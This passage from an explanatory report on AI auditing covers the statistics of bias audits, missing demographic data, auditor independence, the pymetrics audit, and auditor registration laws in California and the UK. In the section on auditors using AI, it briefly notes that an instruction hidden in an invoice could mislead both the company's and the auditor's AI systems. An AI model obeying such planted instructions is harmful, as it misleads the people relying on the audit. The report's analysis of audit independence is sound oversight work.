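The auditor multiplies this by 1.96 to get 0.669. The interval is −0.405 plus or minus 0.669, which runs from −1.075 to 0.264. Converted back from logarithms, it runs from 0.34 to 1.30. The women's true chance of selection could be anywhere from about a third of the men's to 30 per cent higher.

With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.54 and 0.82. That would rule out equal treatment, but not quite a ratio of 0.80. To rule out 0.80, the auditor would need about 540 people in each group.

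The supermarket's ratio of 0.75 comes from 1,000 applicants, and its interval runs from 0.57 to just under 1.00. The chain still failed its criterion, because the criterion applied to the year's actual figures. But a reader who wants to know how the software will treat next year's applicants also needs to see the interval.

The right conclusion from two groups of 40 depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur describe two possible starting points. The auditor can presume that the tool complies until the evidence shows otherwise, or presume that it doesn't comply. An interval of 0.34 to 1.30 isn't enough to fail the tool under the first presumption or to pass it under the second. Presuming compliance also rewards a company for handing over as little data as possible, because a smaller sample is less likely to prove noncompliance.

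New York's rules refer to a "statistically significant" audit but don't name the presumption that the auditor is testing. Cen and Alur point out that significance applies only to rejecting a presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant confirmation.

Presuming non-compliance when evidence is missing would give companies a reason to share data, but it would be harsh on a small employer that hires a few people a year and could never collect enough evidence to show that it complies. A better finding for such an employer is "inconclusive". The European Commission's rules allow a similar finding and require auditors who can't reach reasonable assurance to explain why in their report.

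An auditor who calculates many ratios is also likely to get false alarms. The New York reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained about 30 ratios each. If 30 ratios were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79 per cent. Ratios in a real audit overlap, so the figure would differ, but one bad result among 30 is weak evidence of bias.

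### When nobody recorded race, sex or disability

The auditor can't do any of these calculations without knowing which group each person belongs to. Many employers don't collect data on disability, as ORCAA noted in its audit of HireVue, and applicants often decline to state their race. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) observes that an audit with missing labels can't establish who was harmed, or whether a company's attempt to fix a disparity worked. The company may have helped one group at the expense of people the auditor can't identify.

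One workaround is to infer race from other data, such as names and addresses. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for jobs, and a tool selects 40 per cent of the white applicants and 20 per cent of the Black applicants. The true ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.50. If the auditor's method mislabels a random fifth of each group, the group labelled white contains 800 white and 200 Black applicants, and the group labelled Black contains the reverse. The tool selected 360 of the 1,000 people labelled white and 240 of the 1,000 labelled Black. The ratio appears to be 0.67, so the audit understates the disparity.

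Inferred labels can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose the method labels every white applicant correctly but mistakes 200 Black applicants for white because they live in wealthy, mostly white areas. If the tool selected half of those 200, the auditor might count 500 selected out of 1,200 "white" applicants and 100 out of 800 "Black" ones, a selection-rate ratio of 0.30, when the true ratio is still 0.50. An auditor with only the inferred labels can't tell which of these errors has occurred.

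*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regression, a statistical method that compares groups while holding other factors constant. When an analyst uses inferred race as a category, the estimated gap for one group mixes the gaps for several groups, depending on who gets mistaken for whom. The paper recommends using such tests as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination.

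It may help to use probabilities instead of assigning everyone to a single category. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested this on a dataset that included people's recorded race, so the results could be checked against the true answer. For the income disparity that the method could identify best, the estimate was 0.034, compared with 0.028 from the recorded data. The standard error was 0.017, however, so the estimate was still rough. The paper also warns that an off-the-shelf method for inferring race may not be well calibrated. For example, of the people it gives a 70 per cent chance of being Black, more or fewer than 70 per cent may be Black.

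New York's rules forbid bias audits from using inferred labels for race or sex. This keeps inference errors out of the published ratios, but it also leaves out everyone who didn't state their race or sex. A separate, clearly marked analysis using inferred labels could at least show whether the results for those people need a closer look.

Auditors can answer some questions without labels. They can send the software pairs of applications that are identical except for the name, or lengthen recorded test times to imitate a disability. These tests show whether the software reacts to what the auditor changed. They wouldn't detect software that favours people from certain schools, for example, even if very few Black applicants attended those schools.

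### When an audit goes out of date

Evidence from a sound audit may be irrelevant to a later version of the system. This can happen even if the model stays the same, because the settings around it can change, such as its instructions, its filters and the tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". If the supermarket chain cut the number of names on each page from 20 to ten, far fewer applicants would reach a first page, and the gap between women and men could change with no change to the software. A change in who applies could also alter the gap.

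New York's one-year limit is based on the age of the audit, regardless of what has changed since. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing to what the auditor is checking. They suggest reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing decisions such as a new model's release when they happen, and using automated monitoring for settings and behaviour that change constantly. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on how big a change should trigger a new review.

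*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* recommends that audits specify triggers for reassessment. The supermarket's auditor could write that the opinion lapses when the vendor releases a new version or the chain changes the page length. A trigger based on results is harder to set. The chain receives applications from about 33 women and 50 men a month. Even if the software gave both sexes the same chance, luck alone would put one sex's impact ratio below 0.80 in about two months out of three. The chain would soon learn to ignore a monthly alarm set at 0.80. A figure covering the past six or twelve months would be steadier but would take longer to reveal a real problem.

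## How independent can an auditor be when the audited company pays?

An auditor can gather good evidence and still write a lenient report. Most AI auditors have a reason to be lenient, because the company they examine pays them and can hire someone else next year.

### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the accountancy profession's global code of ethics, lists five threats to an auditor's objectivity. The AI examples below are invented.

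| Threat | What can go wrong | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The auditor stands to gain from a particular result | One vendor of hiring software provides 40 per cent of an audit firm's income |
| Self-review | The auditor judges their own earlier work | A firm tunes a bank's credit model in spring and audits it in autumn |
| Advocacy | The auditor takes the client's side in public | An auditor tells a city council that a client's software is fair, then audits it |
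| Familiarity | The auditor is too close to the client to be sceptical | The vendor's head of AI used to be the auditor's boss |
| Intimidation | The auditor gives in to pressure | A vendor threatens to cut off access to its model unless the auditor drops a finding |

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of £10,000 a year from the vendor of the supermarket's ranking software and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If failing the software would lose the contract, an honest fail costs the firm £50,000. A false pass costs nothing unless somebody discovers it, but then the firm might lose £1 million of other business. The firm therefore makes more money on average from a false pass if the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent. A regulator can change this by making discovery more likely or by reducing what the firm loses when it reports honestly, for example by stopping the vendor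 from choosing its auditor.

Few auditors would make this calculation, but the payment can still influence them. Psychologists have argued that people can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Lenient auditors can also gain an advantage without anyone lying. If ten honest auditors read a vague rule differently and clients choose among them, those with the most generous reading will get the most work. New York's vague rules left plenty of room for such differences in interpretation.

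### An experiment with factory audits

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had been required since 1996 to submit a yearly emissions audit, and most hired and paid a private auditor themselves.

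The system already had safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

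The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were due for such an audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
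- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59 per cent exceeded it in repeat measurements. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to look compliant but not so low as to look suspicious.

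The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. Better firms joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came mainly from the worst plants cutting their water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded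 the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and auditors could take higher pay without doing better work if nobody checked it.

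### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face similar incentives, since an AI vendor usually chooses and pays its auditor, just as the plants did. Checking an auditor's work might even be easier with software, because a stored model usually gives the same rankings when rerun, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day.

The measurements apply less well to AI audits. Gujarat had legal limits and standard instruments, so a large gap between two readings suggested that somebody had cheated or made a mistake, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether software is fair. Rechecks would work best for narrow criteria such as the impact ratio, and worst for broad judgements such as whether a company manages its risks well.

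Auditors also need time to learn a complicated system, so randomly assigning a new one every year is expensive. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Gujarat had more willing audit firms than the experiment needed, but few firms can examine the most capable AI models.

Independence also does nothing about companies that don't get audited. Around three in ten plants in the experiment filed no audit, and the new system didn't clearly change that. Honest audits cut pollution where plants risked penalties, but New York's bias audit law sets no penalty for a bad result.

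### The lesson of Arthur Andersen

Accountants learned the danger of conflicts of interest from the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work, including consulting. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

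Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all of its staff.

Congress responded to Enron's collapse with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress was also responding to other scandals, notably at WorldCom, another Andersen client, so the Act's rules only roughly match the failures at Enron.

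| What went wrong | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Andersen sold Enron consulting and internal auditing as well as the audit | Auditors may not sell certain services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, systems design and internal auditing |
| Enron's managers could put pressure on the auditor | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor |
| Former Andersen staff held senior finance jobs at Enron | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on its audit in the past year |
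| Andersen and Enron had worked together for many years | The partner in charge of the audit must change every five years |
| The profession largely policed itself | The PCAOB inspects auditors and can fine or bar them |

Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, wanted companies to change audit firms regularly. Congress's reforms didn't require this, and they left companies paying their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

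### Which remedies would help AI audits

A ban on contingent fees is the easiest remedy to defend, because an honest auditor loses nothing by it. But it only stops a company from openly paying for a good result. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has much the same incentive to give one, even if the contract doesn't mention future work.

Bans on self-review go further because they remove a conflict completely. They are difficult to apply in AI because many firms sell both advice and audits, and the people who understand a system best have often worked on it. Brundage and colleagues want limits on what else an auditor can sell to a client, but they worry that excluding every expert with a conflict could leave too few qualified auditors. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. These periods would reduce familiarity between the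 two, but a long one could discourage engineers from becoming auditors.

Rotating auditors looks like a weaker safeguard. A new auditor may notice problems the last one had stopped seeing, but Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when auditors were misreporting 29 per cent of readings. The plant still chose the replacement, so a lenient auditor could lose one client and pick up another.

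Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and helps readers who know what to look for. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of these conflicts. But a job applicant who learns that a vendor paid its auditor £40,000 still can't tell how much to discount the result.

The EU's platform rules ban contingent fees and limit consulting and how long an auditor can stay, but the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. Assigning auditors and paying them from pooled fees would change that, and these measures have the best evidence behind them, having been tested as part of Gujarat's package. A city could collect a fee from each vendor of hiring software, assign each vendor an auditor from an approved list for three years, and have a second firm redo one audit in five. The main risk is that whoever runs the pool becomes too friendly with the industry. Duflo and colleagues raise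 a similar worry that the people who repeated the measurements in Gujarat might have begun colluding with auditors if the experiment had lasted longer.

Public auditors don't need the auditee's goodwill to win their next contract. The New York State Comptroller and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) both published findings that must have embarrassed the agencies they examined. But public auditors struggle with technical expertise, as the ANAO did. Governments also set their budgets, and a government may not want a thorough audit of its own software.

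### The pymetrics audit

Researchers at Northeastern University tried to make a company-funded audit as independent as they could. pymetrics sold software that had job applicants play short online games and recommended those who played like an employer's successful staff. In Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the auditors describe the terms they agreed with the company before starting work in 2020:

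- pymetrics paid the university through a research grant rather than paying the auditors directly.
- The university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings.
- The auditors could publish results that made pymetrics look bad, though they had to give it 30 days to fix any problem first.
- pymetrics could comment on drafts, but the auditors had the final say.
- Only source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential.

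In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson also published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted copy of the final report. He had to sign an agreement not to work for pymetrics's competitors, which protected the company's secrets. A cooling-off rule would instead have kept him from taking a job at pymetrics.

The company claimed that it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before launch. The auditors read the code and confirmed that it did the calculation correctly and didn't use race or sex to train the models. They then acted as a dishonest employer and fed the software manipulated staff data, but couldn't get a biased model past the test.

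The auditors found that the software let a pymetrics data scientist launch a model without running the fairness test. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They also worried about how the software filled in missing scores, because the amount of missing data differed between groups, but other methods made little difference to the fairness results.

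Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to limits they stated. They had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They also didn't test whether the games predict who will be good at a job, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists. Pymetrics itself drew the random sample of models they examined.

Some critics think the questions an audit leaves out matter most. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) propose auditing the assumptions vendors use to justify their hiring tools. For pymetrics, that would mean asking why a game would identify good employees.

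The way the audit was published also made the separation between auditor and client less clear. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the report Wilson, Mislove and colleagues gave the company, has no pymetrics co-author, but the academic paper lists four pymetrics employees as authors. According to the paper, these employees didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results. That may well be true, but an auditor of company accounts wouldn't publish the audit opinion jointly with the client.

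A later study found racial disparities that the audit's scope had left out. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics's models had scored between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when jobs were taken separately, 10.6 per cent of them had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants. Those jobs received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The researchers knew the race of only 40 per cent of applicants, so the true figures could be different. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that pymetrics's current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

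Both studies can be right. Wilson and colleagues checked pymetrics' pre-launch test, which the company ran on people who had already played the games. A model can pass that test and still produce a large gap among the people who apply for a particular job. The auditors warned that the test group might not represent real applicants, but their audit did not cover the company's checks on models already in use.

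Nothing suggests that the fee changed what the auditors found. The company's influence is easier to see in the scope, because the two sides agreed in advance which choices the auditors wouldn't question. Paying the auditor early and guaranteeing the right to publish don't remove that influence. The later study also needed the company's cooperation, since pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, but the research agreement gave the company no power to edit or veto the research.

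### The case for paid auditors

The best argument for paid auditors is that companies are more likely to give access to someone who has signed a contract. No outsider could have read pymetrics's source code or watched its staff build a model.

Wilson and colleagues add that somebody has to pay for audits. If only unpaid audits counted as independent, people without a salary or grant from elsewhere couldn't do them, and universities might pressure graduate students to work for nothing. Public money would solve this, but there isn't much of it.

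Reputation also gives a paid auditor a reason to be strict, because a pass from a firm known for passing everybody is worth little, but this isn't always enough. False reporting was widespread in Gujarat, even though Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more there. Arthur Andersen also had an excellent reputation before Enron.

Reputation and the fear of lawsuits help keep auditors honest only if someone can find out that an audit was wrong. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its accounts, but biased hiring software can run for years without a similar event to expose it, and rejected applicants seldom have the data to prove bias. The case for letting companies pay their own auditors is therefore much stronger where someone regularly repeats a sample of the auditors' work.

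### When the auditor uses AI

Auditors have begun to use AI systems for some of their work, such as testing a company's controls on all its transactions instead of a sample. If the auditor's AI and the company's AI run on the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, which makes the audit less independent regardless of who pays for it. For example, an instruction hidden in an invoice may mislead both systems.

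*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* sets out the arithmetic. Suppose the company's system and the auditor's system each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If the company's own checks and the audit each miss 10 per cent of faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5 per cent. With a correlation of 1 it is 10 per cent, so the audit finds no faults that the company's checks missed.

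Adding AI auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. A group of *n* auditors is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between them, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. Switching vendors also helps less than one might hope. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

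The paper proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, safeguards and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | Logs that the provider could alter |
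| 2 | An outside firm that the auditee pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No trained components | Records made inside verified secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so even an auditor that a regulator appoints and pays would get 0 if it relied on the auditee's own model. If either side won't disclose which model it uses, the middle grade can't be higher than 1. A named person, never an AI system, must sign the opinion.

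In the paper's calculations, an outside firm using the auditee's model family catches and reports 8.9 per cent of the faults it is worst at finding, while an in-house team with a different AI and tamper-proof records catches and reports 51.6 per cent. Both figures come from assumed values, so they illustrate the paper's argument and don't measure any real audit.

They also show that the three separate grades are more useful to a reader than the overall one. The in-house team gets an overall grade of 1, yet it outperforms an audit graded 2 on all three, which catches 45.8 per cent.

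A simpler form of the proposal is still worth adopting, because existing independence rules mostly concern people and money. New York's definition of an independent auditor, for example, doesn't cover shared AI models. If the supermarket's vendor had built its ranking software on a commercial language model, an auditor could meet that definition while using the same model to check the rankings. Auditors could start by stating in their reports which models they used, and could recheck the most important findings by hand.

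## Who may work as an AI auditor, and who checks the auditor?

Rules on fees and conflicts of interest don't help when an honest auditor lacks the skill to do the job. A company can check that a lawyer holds a licence before hiring one, but when it hires an AI auditor it mostly has to rely on the auditing firm's reputation and description of its own methods.

### What an auditor has to know

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked 15 people working in auditing, model evaluation, standard-setting or training what an AI assurance profession would need. The study was a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group.

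The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical skill (especially in statistics), knowledge of law and policy, and experience of corporate risk management. They doubted that one person would have all of these in depth, so they preferred teams. In the supermarket audit, a statistician would check whether chance could explain the gap between women and men. A lawyer would know what the four-fifths rule does and doesn't prove, and a risk manager would ask whether the named manager had any power over the software. The three would also have to understand one another, which Groves and colleagues count as a skill in itself. A small audit firm may struggle to employ all three.

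The interviewees agreed much less about what auditors should do. Some with a background in finance wanted to keep the word "audit" for work with precise criteria and consequences, while others found it useful for describing their services to clients. The skills an auditor needs also depend on the system. Methods for testing a hiring model for bias are fairly well established, but testing a chatbot means designing prompts and seeing how small changes in wording affect the answers. One interviewee said that evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, was "80% non-overlapping" with evaluating other generative models. An auditor who qualified on hiring software in 2023 may therefore know little about auditing a recruiting agent today.

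Fifteen interviews can't show how common these opinions are, and several interviewees had a stake in the answers. When Groves and colleagues asked who should certify auditors, many suggested their own organisation.

### Certificates, accreditation and registers

A client could look for several kinds of credential, and the words for them are easy to mix up.

| Credential | Who or what gets it | What it tells a client | What it leaves open |
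|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certificate | A person | The holder passed a course or an exam | Whether the course was any good |
| Process certificate | A method, such as a bias test | The method follows a technical standard | Whether it suits the client's system |
| Accreditation | A firm that tests, inspects or certifies | A national body found it competent and impartial for a stated type of work | How well it does other work |
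| Registration | A person or a firm | The auditor is on an official list | What the auditor had to do to get there |

Registration varies the most. Dentists have to meet professional standards before they can register, but joining some registers takes little more than a form and a fee.

BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance, aimed partly at companies' own staff. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that the quality of existing certificates was difficult to judge. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. An interviewee in a study by Groves and colleagues said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it was hard to tell them apart.

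Certificates can also mislead. Experienced auditors with plenty of clients have little reason to sit an exam, so a new certificate might mostly identify beginners. A general certificate could also make its holder overconfident. Groves and colleagues worry that someone trained only in general AI auditing might approve a medical or financial system without recognising the dangers specific to that field. They recommend a modular certificate with separate tracks for each specialism.

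Even a good exam tests only whether an auditor can do the work, not whether they will report honestly. Gujarat's pollution auditors had to renew their certification regularly, but false reports were still common.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known certificate in this area, for ISO/IEC 42001, goes to the company that builds or uses AI. This international standard covers how an organisation manages AI. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, keeps records and reviews how well the arrangements work. It can then pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard.

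ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against such requirements. In September 2025, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was still piloting accreditation for these certifiers.

Suppose the vendor of the supermarket's ranking software has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier would have checked that the vendor has a procedure for assessing bias and looked for evidence that staff use it. But the standard doesn't set a minimum impact ratio or a maximum error rate. The vendor's staff could have calculated a ratio of 0.75 for women and recorded it as an acceptable risk, and the vendor could still have got its certificate. The certifier also wouldn't have tested the version of the software that the vendor released a month later. The certificate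 is evidence about how the vendor manages its AI, and very indirect evidence about whether any one model is fair or safe.

Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought it was weak evidence even about management. They complained that such standards often cover whether a process exists but not how good it is. One auditor said a company could meet some of the criteria by doing very little or an enormous amount. Others found the standard so general that two auditors in the same industry might apply it differently.

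Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 could reply that a standard has to be general if hospitals, banks and software vendors are all to use it. Good management also makes a proper audit easier. Some audit clients can't list their own models, and a company that follows the standard should at least be able to do that. The main danger is that customers mistake the certificate for approval of the product. In a UK survey that Groves and colleagues cite, 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale.

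### California's register

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. The final text of one, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. So if the supermarket chain hired someone to check its software against the chain's own promise of "fair treatment", the auditor probably wouldn't have to register.

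To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and gives the agency:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws it audits against
- any certificates or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words
- its standard procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate

The auditor may black out trade secrets in the procedure. It doesn't have to pass an exam or show that it has ever done an audit. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills as a group, but registration doesn't include a test of this. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must also display their registration number in advertisements, and some clients will probably mistake it for an endorsement.

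The rules about reports are stricter. A registered auditor must give the auditee a report covering the scope, the results and the evidence behind them, suggested remedies where appropriate, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The report must also disclose anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. Many of New York's bias audits would have been more useful with these disclosures. But the auditor only has to give the report to the auditee, and the law doesn't stop a company from quoting the good parts and leaving out the rest, as HireVue's press release did.

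AB 1405 also bans self-review. A firm can't audit anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee. It can't assign anyone who worked for the auditee in the past 12 months and had an important role in whatever the audit covers. A reasonable fee doesn't count as a conflict of interest. The law doesn't name contingent fees, but its general ban on interests that could impair independence would probably cover them.

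Earlier drafts of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans them from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company days after signing a favourable report. The dropped rule would have made auditing less attractive to engineers who might later want to work for an AI company, but the remaining one does little about an auditor who is hoping for an offer.

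### California's verification organisations

The other law, SB 813, is about expertise. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". These are auditors that have shown they can assess AI systems' risks and explain the measurements behind their assessments. Companies, universities and non-profits can all apply.

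An applicant has to submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. A designated organisation may charge those companies market rates, but its pay can't depend on the result. Every year it has to report on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence. The agency must set up a procedure for suspending organisations or ending their designation, for example over false statements in audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

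SB 813, unlike the Illinois law on the largest AI developers, doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations or to be audited at all. But it gives companies one reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A company that expects lawsuits may pay for an audit for this reason, but it would want one that helps its defence, so how strictly the agency polices its designated organisations will matter a great deal.

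The law changed considerably in the legislature. As Groves and colleagues describe it, the 2025 version would have had the state's Attorney General certify private regulatory organisations. A later version, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, would have created a state commission and covered audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance. The final law leaves the work to an existing agency, which must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, but their employers would benefit from lenient criteria.

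### Britain's consortium

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered certifying audit methods and accrediting audit firms, but concluded that the market wasn't ready for either. Technical standards were still developing, and audit firms often combine methods differently for each client. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have stayed out because of the cost.

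The government decided to start with the people who do the work, and planned a consortium to support them. In its first year, the consortium would develop a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills auditors need, and identify the information they need from clients. A professional certificate or register could follow, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is one of the more mature parts of AI assurance. The government thought setting up a regulated profession immediately might be premature.

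The consortium was announced in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other core members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. The list doesn't include a trade union or a consumer group. BCS says a professional register is the likely way for auditors to show that they follow the code.

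By late 2026, auditors still had little to sign up to. In September, *One year on* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, described the code, the skills framework and the information map as "underway". On 30 November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) said the consortium was driving work on the profession but didn't mention a finished code or framework. The consortium's own timetable runs to about the middle of 2027, so the work isn't late.

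BCS has argued publicly for a profession. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports a speech in which its deputy president, Emma Logan, compared AI assurance with medicine and law, where society learned "sometimes painfully" what happens when nobody tests expertise. She added that four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethics training or certification. BCS has an interest in the outcome, since it offers its own certificates and had called for a register before it took charge of the consortium. Logan's argument may still be right, but that interest is a good reason for someone other than BCS to judge whether the eventual register works.

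The code's biggest weakness may be that it is voluntary. An auditor who breaks it could be removed from the register and still sell audits. Groves and colleagues conclude that any certification scheme will need a way to deal with malpractice, and two of their interviewees suggested giving regulators that job.

### Is it too early?

The case against registering auditors now is that the field is too young. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), third-party audits of AI systems had arisen only recently. The UK government also worried that certifying audit methods might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. On this view, a state that registers auditors before standards are settled must either accept nearly everyone, which makes the register meaningless, or choose a method too early and leave auditors stuck with it.

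New York offers some support for this argument. The city wrote one statistic into its rules, and auditors have calculated it whether or not it suits the tool. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees feared that adopting poor standards, even briefly, would make audits merely symbolic and damage the profession's credibility. Others thought New York's law was a useful start because it made audits normal.

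Supporters of registration answer that standards won't form without it. If anyone can sell an "AI audit", firms have little reason to agree on what one is, and a careful firm loses business to a cheaper one that does less. A register would at least let people compare their methods. Supporters include Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, which backed both California laws as complementary. Writing for BABL AI, Werner (2025) announced the firm's support for the register in *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*. BABL AI sells audits and auditor training, so it could gain from a rule that burdens less careful competitors.

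The final version of AB 1405 is a compromise. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The legislature also moved the start date from January 2027 to January 2029, which gives standard-setters two more years.

The objection that it is too early is strongest against a licence, because the state can't write a fair exam while experts disagree about what auditors should know. It is much weaker against a register based mainly on disclosure, because auditors can describe their methods before anyone has decided which methods are best. But clients learn very little about an auditor's skill from such a register.

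Cost is a more practical objection. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency set fees up to the reasonable cost of running the register. If 100 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. A Big Four firm could easily afford that, but it might put a three-person specialist firm out of business. With 1,000 auditors, the fee would be $5,000. The legislature could also pay part of the cost from taxes.

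### Accountants or technical specialists?

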